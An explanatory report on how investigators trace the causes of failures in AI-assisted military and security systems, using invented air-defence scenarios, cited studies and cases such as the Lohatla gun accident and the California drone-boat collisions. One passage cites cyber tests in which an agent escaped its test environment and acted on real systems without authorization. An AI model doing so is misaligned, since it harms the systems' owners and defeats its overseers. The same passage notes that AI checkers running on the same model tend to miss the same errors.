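# Finding the Cause When an AI-Assisted Military or Security System Fails

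## What an investigation of an AI-assisted failure has to explain

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence to pick objects out of drone video, rank targets, read intelligence reports and defend computer networks. Sometimes such a system harms people or equipment its users didn't mean to harm. Any such result is a misfire, even if nobody fired a weapon. An air-defence battery that destroys a friendly aircraft has misfired, and so has a security program that cuts off a hospital's network because it mistook ordinary traffic for an attack. Investigators have to work out what the software and its users each contributed, whether the fault lay in how the parts were joined, and what the organization did that allowed the misfire.

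These systems are no longer rare. The US military's main one is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and manages targets. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the figure above 100,000 by September 2026. The platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. A school in Minab was also struck in that war, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) discussed the strike alongside the military's plans for AI. Older automated systems were also involved in disasters, including in 2003, when Patriot missiles shot down allied aircraft over Iraq.

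### From detection to action

Armed forces divide targeting into steps that vary with each country's doctrine. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses them into four phases. Commanders set goals; staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack; a unit carries out the mission, which includes finding and attacking the target; and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. The weapon goes off during the mission, but the decision to use it may rest on a target list that somebody drew up long before.

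AI can be used at almost any point in the targeting process. In Maven, computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each. The platform also merges data from many sources. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Other software may nominate a person as a target because the person's movements resemble those of known suspects, or rank the aircraft that could make a strike by distance, fuel and time. Language models answer questions in plain English and process documents that users upload. The user can then order the strike from the same screen. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool that uses software agents to propose the options.

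Cyber defence can go through the same steps without human involvement. A program that detects unusual traffic may block it, or disconnect a machine from the network, before an analyst has seen an alert.

Most of the targeting software above is decision support, software that finds, ranks or summarizes options for a person who formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. It doesn't have to contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

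An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, so the investigator has to examine earlier human decisions about which kinds of target it could attack, where, and for how long. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The investigator then has to explain both why the output was wrong and why the person accepted it. One common explanation for accepting it is automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

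The two kinds of system are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The Patriot has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun therefore conclude that a system's category can depend on how a unit has configured it. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine the decision-support systems that Israel has reportedly used since October 2023. They argue that software that identifies, selects and nominates targets can displace meaningful human involvement even though a person still approves each strike.

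### Four kinds of cause in one battery

In an invented example, an air-defence battery guards a military airfield. A radar tracks everything in the air nearby. A trained model classifies each track as an aircraft, a drone or a missile and gives it a score. A data link supplies the airfield's schedule of friendly flights. All of this reaches one screen, where the software recommends whether to fire and an officer decides.

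A model error occurs when the AI component produces a wrong output from an input it was meant to handle. For example, the radar supplies a clean track of a friendly transport plane on an ordinary approach, and the classifier labels it a cruise missile.

An operator error occurs when the people using the system fail to do what they could reasonably have done with what they knew. For example, standing orders tell an officer to call the control tower before firing at anything on the approach path. The phone line works and there is a minute to spare, but the officer fires without calling.

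An integration fault lies in the links between parts (data, interfaces, databases, procedures), and it can occur even if each part works as specified. For example, if the airfield sends its schedule in local time and the battery's software reads it as Greenwich time, a plane due now can appear on the screen as due in three hours.

An organizational cause is a decision about staffing, training, tempo, maintenance or rules that made the failure possible or likely. For example, a headquarters that is short of people might put the crew on fourteen-hour shifts and cancel the exercise in which crews practise overruling the classifier.

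All four can occur in a single night. For example, a transport aircraft comes in to land at ten in the evening, and the classifier labels it a cruise missile. The officer looks for a friendly flight that would explain the track and finds none due for three hours. It is the thirteenth hour of the shift, and nobody on the crew has ever practised overruling the classifier. The officer fires without calling the tower, killing everyone aboard.

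The usual way to sort this out is the counterfactual test, which asks whether the harm would still have happened if one element had been different. If the label had been right, the software would not have recommended firing. If the screen had shown the right time, the officer would have seen that a friendly plane was due. A call to the tower would have settled the matter, and a rested, practised crew would probably have made that call. So the first three elements pass the test, and the fourth probably does. They cannot be treated as shares of a whole, because changing any one of them would have prevented all of the harm. An inquiry that attributes 40% of an accident to the model has measured something else, and should explain what the figure measures.

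Whether a failure counts as a model error or an operator error also depends on facts outside the event. If the classifier's specification excluded steep approaches and the transport was flying one, the misclassification was not a model error, and investigators have to ask who put that classifier beside that runway. If the telephone line was dead, an officer with a missile warning, an empty schedule and a minute to act may have done what anyone could reasonably have done, in which case there was no operator error.

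### Immediate causes and contributory factors

Accident reports usually separate the immediate cause, the event or condition that directly produced the harm, from contributory factors, which made the accident more likely or worse. The crash of a British F-35B on take-off is a military example that did not involve AI. The inquiry's final report, as quoted in Defence Connect's *Key findings released for UK's F-35B crash*, named one causal factor: a protective cover left in the engine intake, which deprived the engine of thrust. It listed as contributory factors that the crew had not removed all such covers at the same time and that a handover which should have mentioned them never took place. In an interim report, the UK Ministry of Defence (2022) had already attributed the forgotten cover to "a combination of human, organisational and procedural factors".

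Investigators use different tests to decide whether a factor contributed to an accident. Under the international rules for civil air accidents, as reproduced by the airline pilots' federation IFALPA, a factor contributed if its absence "would have reduced the probability" of the accident or made its consequences less severe. Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, has a stricter test. Under its *Investigation report terminology*, a factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. "Probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more.

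The two definitions can classify the same fact differently. Suppose the long shifts raised the chance of the shootdown from 50% to 80%. Under the international definition, they are a contributing factor because shorter shifts would have lowered that chance. Under the Australian definition, they fail the main test because the accident would still have had an even chance of happening with shorter shifts. Unless they qualify on one of the other grounds, the bureau would list them, if at all, as an "other factor that increased risk". If long shifts appear under "contributing factors" in one report but not in another, the difference may come from the definitions.

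### Cause, responsibility and blame

People often treat three questions as one: what caused the harm, who was responsible for it, and who is blamed for it. The first is about events, and the counterfactual test can help answer it. Responsibility depends on who had a duty to prevent the harm and enough knowledge and control to do so. Blame depends on whom commanders, courts, newspapers or the public later decide to hold at fault.

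In the invented battery, the answers about cause, responsibility and blame can differ. Nobody would have died if the transport's pilot had diverted to another airfield, so the choice to land passes the counterfactual test, but the pilot did nothing wrong. The classifier was a cause but cannot be responsible for anything. The planner who dropped the exercise may bear considerable responsibility and never appear in a news story, while the officer, whose name is on the firing log, takes most of the blame. AI lengthens the list of candidates because a system's owner, operator, manufacturer and designer may all have contributed to the failure, as Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*.

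Rules require safety investigators to separate cause from fault. Under the international definitions, naming a cause "does not imply the assignment of fault". British military safety inquiries into air accidents are "no blame" by regulation, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiries and Non-Statutory Inquiries* allows the police to investigate the same event in parallel, so urgent safety findings need not wait for a prosecution.

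### What learned models add

Automation caused problems long before machine learning. A designer automates a task because the machine does it better, then leaves a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's study of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, as writing that people are "very poor" at this. Learned models have the same problem and make the investigator's work harder in several other ways.

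When a well-calibrated AI model reports 91% confidence, it is still wrong about nine times in 100, so a single wrong label does not prove a defect. The confidence score can also become misleading when the model is moved to a new location. Suppose engineers tuned an air-defence battery's classifier on a test range where half the tracks were missiles. On that range, a track that scores 91% is a missile 91% of the time. The battery is then moved to an airfield where a thousand friendly aircraft pass for every missile. The radar evidence behind a 91% score still favours a missile by about ten to one, but the odds before considering that evidence are a thousand to one against, so the track is a missile only about one time in a hundred. An inquiry could call this an organizational cause, because nobody ordered a retuning, or an integration fault, because the screen shows a score that is no longer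 accurate at the new location.

A learned model's behaviour is encoded in a mass of numerical weights rather than in written rules. In older automation, an investigator can find and read the rule that misclassified an aircraft, but with a learned model the investigator mostly has to rerun it on the same or slightly altered inputs and watch what changes. Williams and Yampolskiy cite work in which an alteration as small as one pixel made an image classifier fail. Blanchard and Bruun add that such failures can be hard to predict and barely perceptible to the user, who sometimes notices them only after serious harm.

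Because models are updated, investigators may also end up testing a different model from the one in use on the day of the failure, unless somebody has kept the old version. The US Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) adopted an AI strategy in January 2026 that aims to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A model can also change for reasons unrelated to its performance. After a contract dispute in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the Anthropic model behind Maven's language functions, within six months.

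Finally, one screen may combine the output of several models. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Staff used to transfer detections between systems by hand, which was slow and risked copying errors, but meant that a person looked at each detection. Now a language model can take in thousands of detections from vision models and report a pattern. If some of the detections are false, the summary may present them as fact, and the person reading it may be unable to tell which model went wrong.

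### Three views of where to look

Investigators who accept all of this still disagree about how to find the cause. Some would trace the failure to the part that did not work, because engineers can test and repair a part, then check that the repair worked. Others would look first to the people who chose to build, field and use the system, because software acts only within limits that people have set. A third group would treat the accident as a failure of the whole system of controls over machines and people, which can break down even when every part works and everyone follows the rules.

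## The case for tracing the failure to a faulty part

Some engineers look first for a faulty part because they need something specific to fix before the system goes back into use. If they find that the classifier mistakes steep approaches for missiles, a team can retrain it, run it on thousands of recorded approaches and check whether the mistake is gone. A finding that the software and the crew both performed poorly is too vague to act on. A successful repair also fixes the defect in every battery with the same software version, while replacing a careless officer makes only one crew safer.

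A "part" can be the AI model, but it can also be a database, a data link, a clock setting or a written procedure. An engineer can even treat a team of human reviewers as a part with a measurable error rate. The faulty part doesn't have to be the only cause. An engineer can accept that tired crews and hurried commanders matter and still want investigators to start with what they can test, because they can rerun a suspect classifier as often as they need to but can't rerun a decision to cut training.

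### From saved logs to tested error rates

Investigators first need to preserve the logs and the exact configuration that produced them: the model's weights, its prompts, the surrounding software, the databases it used and the settings that control randomness. If the system included an agent (a language model that carries out a task in steps using tools), they also need its stored memory and permissions, which affect its behaviour from one job to the next. This evidence lets them establish what the screen displayed and when, and how the crew responded.

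Software updates can undermine this step. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about the previous configuration may no longer be valid after a prompt, model or tool changes.

Next, the investigators rebuild the inputs as they stood at the time, so that they can tell a model error from an integration fault. If the data link had dropped a friendly flight from the schedule, software that found no friendly flight was working properly. Checking the inputs can be slow. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that had failed at web research, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, their experts had to go through the browser history and visit each site to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. In a military inquiry, there may be no recording of the live sensor feed, or the engineers who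 understand the model may not have clearance to see the data. Somebody may also have tampered with the inputs, and an accurate reconstruction would then contain the same false data.

The investigators then replay the event by running the preserved system on the rebuilt inputs. A conventional program will usually repeat its mistake, but language models often choose their words partly at random, so a replay may come out differently. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, note that random decisions by agents can produce substantially different records from the same system and the same task. One replay therefore proves little, but many replays let investigators estimate how often the error occurs. If the wrong target appears in six of 200 replays, the model makes this error about 3% of the time on this input. A run of clean replays does not rule out the error, because an error with a true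 rate of 3% will fail to appear in 100 replays about one time in 20.

Once a replay reproduces the failure, the investigators can change one element at a time. They might correct the schedule, put back the previous model, or raise the score at which the software recommends firing. If the harm disappears, the element they changed passes the counterfactual test. The officer's role is much harder to test this way than the software's, because the officer can't repeat the decision without knowing how it ended. The nearest substitute is to show other trained officers the same screen, hidden among ordinary cases, and count how many choose to fire.

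The last step is to compare the result with the system's tested error rate. Suppose a targeting model nominates 1,000 targets and 50 are false. If acceptance tests had found a 5% error rate, the model performed as its buyer knew it would, and investigators should ask why the buyer accepted that rate. If the tests had found 2%, investigators would expect about 20 false targets, and chance alone would almost never produce 50. The model, the inputs or the surroundings must have changed since the tests.

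This comparison requires both numbers, the 50 and the 1,000. Pan and colleagues point out that incident records rarely include exposure, such as the number of miles, task-hours or tool calls, so a failure rate usually can't be calculated from them. The errors also have to be independent. If a single outdated map produced 30 of the 50 false targets, there were only about 21 separate errors, and the excess over 20 almost disappears.

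### When several causes are each necessary

Zhang and colleagues formally define the counterfactual test for systems of AI agents. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step t of a failed run contains a "decisive error" if replacing its action with a correct one, while leaving all earlier steps unchanged, changes Z from 1 to 0. If several steps qualify, they name the earliest as the cause.

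The definition doesn't specify what happens after step t. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions. Jin and colleagues let the system continue from the corrected step, so it may still fail for another reason. An early error therefore meets the definition more easily under Zhang and colleagues' version. Military investigators face the same choice when they ask what would have happened if the label had been right. They can assume that the officer would have done everything properly, or they can allow for the chance that a tired officer would have fired anyway.

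Choosing the earliest decisive error makes sense when repairing software, since there is little point in correcting step 40 if step 6 had already sent the run off course. It works less well for the airfield shootdown, because an accident's history, unlike a log, has no fixed starting point. Investigators would choose the cancelled exercise, which came long before the wrong label and the shot, or, if they went back further, the decision to buy the battery.

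The test can also miss a faulty part when another part has the same fault. Suppose two classifiers both label the transport plane a missile, and the software recommends firing if either one does. Correcting only one would not change the recommendation, so neither passes the test, even though together they caused it. Investigators therefore have to correct such parts together as well as one at a time.

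### Dividing the excess between model and review

Over many cases, engineers can do something the test cannot do for a single accident, which is to divide the harm between causes. Take the 1,000 nominated targets again, with 50 false ones. Hurried reviewers pass 70% of the false targets, so 35 get through. Suppose a better model would have nominated only 20 false targets, and better review would have passed only 20% of whatever false targets it received. The number that get through is then:

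| | Hurried review (70% passed) | Better review (20% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use (50 false) | 35 | 10 |
| Better model (20 false) | 14 | 4 |

Both corrections together would have prevented 31 false targets, but the share attributed to the model depends on which correction comes first. Correcting the model first reduces the total from 35 to 14, and improving review then reduces it to 4, so the model accounts for 21 and review for 10. Correcting review first reduces the total from 35 to 10, and correcting the model then reduces it to 4. A manufacturer would prefer this second calculation because it attributes 6 false targets to the model and 25 to review.

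The two answers differ because either correction alone would have stopped 15 of the false targets, and whichever comes first gets the credit for all 15. The Shapley value averages each cause's share over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. With two causes there are only two orders, so the model's share is (21 + 6) / 2 = 13.5 and review's share is (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5, which divides the disputed 15 equally between them.

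The result fairly divides an excess over many cases, given a stated standard for better performance, but the split depends heavily on that standard. If better reviewers would have passed 40% of the false targets instead of 20%, the four totals would be 35, 14, 20 and 8, and the split would be 16.5 for the model and 10.5 for review. The larger share moves to the model, although the model hasn't changed. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch the same proportion of false targets whichever model supplies them. A better model might leave only the hard ones, which reviewers would pass more often.

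The table is more useful for choosing a repair than the split, which isn't much help. Better review alone would have stopped 25 false targets and a better model alone 21, and a headquarters can weigh those numbers against the cost of each repair. The split does not mean that the model bears 44% of the blame, and it cannot identify 13.5 particular targets as the model's.

The method gives almost no information about a single accident. It assigns 25% to each of four necessary causes, however different they are, and 20% to each if someone adds a fifth necessary cause to the list.

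### Lists of ways to fail

Investigators have to think of a suspect element before they can swap it, and engineers have drawn up lists to help. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed the list in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* for outsiders, who seldom know the exact cause and have to work from press reports. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The annotator then looks at earlier incidents with the same goal to infer what technology the system probably used. Finally, the annotator uses the goal, the technology and expert knowledge to infer possible technical causes, such as concept drift, in which the world changes after the model's training. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential".

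Annotators gave the first 41 incidents an average of 3.78 technical causes each, and slightly more than half of all the labels were only "potential". This is a reasonable way to list possible causes, but it is poor evidence of how often each one occurs. The annotators partly inferred the labels from earlier cases, so a cause that looked common at the start will tend to keep looking common.

Manufacturers can do better because they know what they built. Many already use failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, how to detect it and how to limit the damage. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI and sort failures into four levels. A technical component may fail, as when a model makes a wrong prediction. An agent's working loop may fail, as when it skips a check or keeps retrying. An agent may exceed its authority. Finally,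 a network of agents or the people who govern it may fail as a whole.

One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues cite cyber tests in which an agent found a way out of its test environment, kept going, affected real systems without authorization, and exposed weak oversight of the test. They also cite experiments in which agents that ran on the same model tended to fail together. Such shared failures matter for any system that uses one AI to check another. If two checkers each miss 10% of false targets and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of them. If the checkers are copies of the same model, that figure could be close to 10%.

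Pan and colleagues also describe a case in which no single component appears to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. An engineer can answer that the system was missing a part, a check on the procedure's date, and adding one is often a good repair. But almost any accident has some missing check that would have prevented it, so looking for one means looking for a better design rather than a faulty part. STAMP, Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents as failures of control, starts from cases like this.

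### Using language models to find the faulty step

When many agents work on one task, they can leave a log of more than a hundred steps. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a language model could read such a log and find the mistake. For their dataset, Who&When, they collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required web research and work with files. Three experts spent about 84 hours in all marking the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels until the three discussed them.

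The researchers tried three ways of having a model, mostly GPT-4o, search the logs for the mistake: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent responsible, and was right 53.5% of the time. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for a random choice. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

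Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that one agent may act many times in a log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Across the logs of one hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors. A manufacturer with hundreds of failures to examine could use such a result to decide which component to work on first, but an inquiry into a single strike could not rely on it.

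Results had improved by October 2026. Jin and colleagues don't ask a language model for a verdict. They pass the log through one and record its internal activity at each step, and a smaller network, trained on 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones, then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause. They compared this method, ReCast, with the main rivals, including GPT-5.6 Luna going step by step. The figures are the percentage of failures in which the top-ranked step was the right one:

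| Logs | Random choice | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 16.4 | 32.0 | 45.4 |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 5.8 | 19.0 | 33.3 |
| Who&When Pro | 25.7 | 63.6 | 91.4 |

The 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, is a poor guide to real investigations. *BLADE* (2026), which tests another attribution method on both benchmarks, reports that the failures in the original Who&When occurred naturally, while researchers injected those in Who&When Pro. Jin and colleagues also trained ReCast on other examples from Who&When Pro before testing it there. For the original Who&When, they trained it on a separate collection, which is closer to what investigators face with an unfamiliar system. Even random choice scores higher on Who&When Pro, so part of the difference in scores comes from the logs themselves.

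Wrong answers can also be far from the right step. In tests with a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions for the hand-built system were off by more than 30 steps. For now, these tools are probably best used to decide what a person should read first. On another set of logs, ReCast's top five suggestions included the right step 78% of the time.

Most of this work uses text logs and assumes a single right answer. *Fine-MFA* (2026) moves closer to military systems with 270 failed runs that include images. Embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, produced 163 of the runs, and agents that operate a computer through its screen produced the other 107. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark that includes more than one perspective on each failure. None of these methods can find a cause that left no trace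 in the log, such as a cancelled exercise.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun had computerised controls but no learned model. The accident is a good test case because people argued for software and for mechanical causes before anyone had examined the evidence.

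Even the basic facts were uncertain. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a computerised gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. The defence minister gave parliament a very different account, which the government published as *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). By this account, eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and the one on the far right stopped firing and was repaired by technicians. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) put the burst at one-eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the minister told parliament the gun fired eight shells in two seconds.

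The argument that software was to blame came mainly from Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a defence company. He told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s, when his company worked on upgrades. He had also heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. A defence commentator added that if a computer error was to blame, the reason might never be known. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reports that a weapons expert from Jane's instead thought a shell had jammed and set off other ammunition, which sent the turret spinning.

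The minister's account already gave a reason to doubt the software explanation. The guns were on their manual setting, with the barrels clamped in position, and the computerised limits on where a gun could point applied only in electric mode.

In January 2008 the minister announced a board of inquiry's findings, which Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*. On the gun that killed the soldiers, a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended inspection, maintenance and a redesign.

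This case shows the strength of the engineers' approach. Both early theories were wrong. The expert from Jane's correctly blamed a mechanical fault, but if the army had acted on his explanation, it would have looked for jammed shells and left the sheared pins in place. Finding the broken part led investigators to the same defect in other guns.

The sheared pin alone was not enough to cause the deaths, since at least nine other guns had sheared pins and had not killed a line of soldiers. Young told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to lack end-stops, which would have kept it from swinging beyond a set arc and cut its power. If he was right, the missing end-stops pass the counterfactual test, as the broken connection does. The manufacturer's silence about the earlier failure may pass it too, since a warning could have prompted an inspection.

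The board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence, but outsiders could not check their reasoning. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, a later defence minister confirmed that the report was complete and told parliament that, because the matter was sensitive, the head of the defence force would brief her in person if she asked. An opposition member was still asking why the gun's fixed safety pins had not confined its fire.

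### The drone boats off California

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat struck it, vaulted over its deck and fell back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported it on 20 August 2025. The footage shows the moving boat hitting a wave just before it rides up, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

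People often mention this collision together with an accident on 23 June in which only one of the boats was a drone. A BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain went into the water and declined medical attention after the rescue.

One person with direct knowledge told Reuters anonymously that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and outside software that controlled the boats. That would be an integration fault, and each company's software could have worked as specified. Two other people said the Pentagon unit that had bought the technology suspended a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris defended its product. A suspension may only be a precaution, and it doesn't show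 whose software failed.

At least three changes would each probably have prevented the July collision. The first boat might not have stalled, the second might have detected a stationary boat and steered away, or the staff might have halted every other boat as soon as one was in trouble. To choose among repairs, investigators would need the logs from both boats and the outside software, with their clocks aligned, because the video shows how the boats met but not what their software had received.

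The June accident should be simpler to resolve. *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a DefenseScoop article, cites a Navy spokesperson who said the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine. A person may have pressed the wrong control, a program may have sent the command, or the vessel may have misread a harmless message. DefenseScoop asked the Navy whether a human or a technical malfunction caused the command, but the Navy did not answer. The AI Incident Database, which Pittaras and McGregor used, bases its entry on that one article and lists both onboard controls and outside command software as allegedly involved. A log that recorded the sender of each command could show whether the order came from a person or a program.

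## The case for looking first to the people who decided

Suppose a log showed that a program, not a person, had started the engine of the drone boat under tow off California. Investigators who look first to people would still ask who connected that program to the engine, and who let a crew tow the vessel while the program could still start it. On this view, investigators can usually trace a faulty part to a decision to build it, buy it or trust it.

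The people who decided include many besides the officer at the screen. A buyer may accept a model that gets 5% of its targets wrong, a headquarters may set how many targets a reviewer has to clear in an hour, and a commander may choose to use the system in a city. An inquiry that starts with the logs can miss these decisions, even though they are often the easiest thing to change. For example, a headquarters can give reviewers more time per target right away, even if no one can improve the model.

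Armed forces hit the wrong people long before they had this software. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes two American strikes in Afghanistan: one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof, a law professor, attributes both to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes. She also cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. She thinks AI can multiply such mistakes but that the remedy is a better process for choosing targets, and she argues the same about the Minab strike. If an organization often misidentified people without a model, removing the model from a later case might not have saved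 anyone.

Engineers rightly point out that people design, buy and switch on every machine, so "people caused it" is true of every accident and can't explain why a particular one happened. Investigators who attribute a failure to human decisions therefore need to identify a specific decision and show that whoever made it could reasonably have chosen differently with the information available. The law of war provides much of the standard for judging what was reasonable.

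### What the law requires of people

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges the people who plan or order an attack to check, as far as is feasible, that they are not aiming at civilians or civilian objects. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Iran have signed the protocol without ratifying it, but most international lawyers regard the duty to take feasible precautions as binding on every state.

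The article does not prohibit a commander from using software to verify a target. A classifier can serve as a source, just as a scout can, if relying on it is reasonable. But if the classifier nominated the target, running it again on the same image verifies very little. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the time, so what was feasible depends largely on how long the officer had and which other sources were available. An officer with 20 seconds for each target may be unable to verify anything. In that case, any breach probably lies with whoever planned the attack at that pace.

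Courts judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on a charge over the devastation of northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the tribunal accepted that the situation as he saw it could justify the decision. But an honest belief is not always enough. In the Galić case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Under that standard, a commander who had a model's test results but never opened them would have a weak defence.

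Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits most misfires badly, because a program is not a subordinate and an honest mistake by a subordinate is not usually a crime.

Accidents often end without a conviction. Crootof accepts that nobody should be criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted wilfully, but she calls the result a "legal loophole for accidents". Victims have no guaranteed way to get compensation, and the US government shields its contractors from product liability. A state can still breach its obligations by carelessly failing to verify.

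A person can also breach a duty without causing the harm. Suppose an officer skips a required database check, but the database wrongly lists the building as a barracks. The check would not have saved anyone, so the omission fails the counterfactual test.

### When following the machine is a mistake

An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have been careless, or may have done what any careful person would have done given what the screen showed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. People can also trust a system too little and reject advice they should have taken, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

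To call reliance excessive, an investigator needs some idea of the right amount. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, take a rule from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a rare event from noisy evidence. Applied to an air-defence officer whose system has just raised an alarm, the rule is:

fire if L > c × (1 − p) / p

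Here p is the probability that an alarm is correct, and c is how many times worse it is to shoot down a friendly aircraft than to let a hostile one through. L is how strongly the officer's own evidence favours "hostile" over "friendly". L should cover only evidence the machine has not already used, or the officer will count the same radar return twice.

If alarms are right 90% of the time and the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/9, so the officer should fire unless the other evidence favours "friendly" by more than nine to one. If shooting down a friend is 20 times worse than the other mistake, the threshold rises to about 2.2, and an officer with no other evidence (L = 1) should hold fire.

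If the manufacturer had told the crew that alarms were right 99% of the time, the threshold would have fallen to about 0.2, and the same officer, following the same rule, would have fired. The officer would have made no error given the information available. The false figure would have led to the shot, so investigators should ask who supplied it and who failed to check it. To find out, they need the training material and test reports as well as the firing log.

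Investigators also have to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. An investigator who knows that the aircraft was an airliner will tend to notice every clue that pointed that way and to overrate how clear those clues were at the time.

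### Experiments with aircraft and advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, which surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an identification, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

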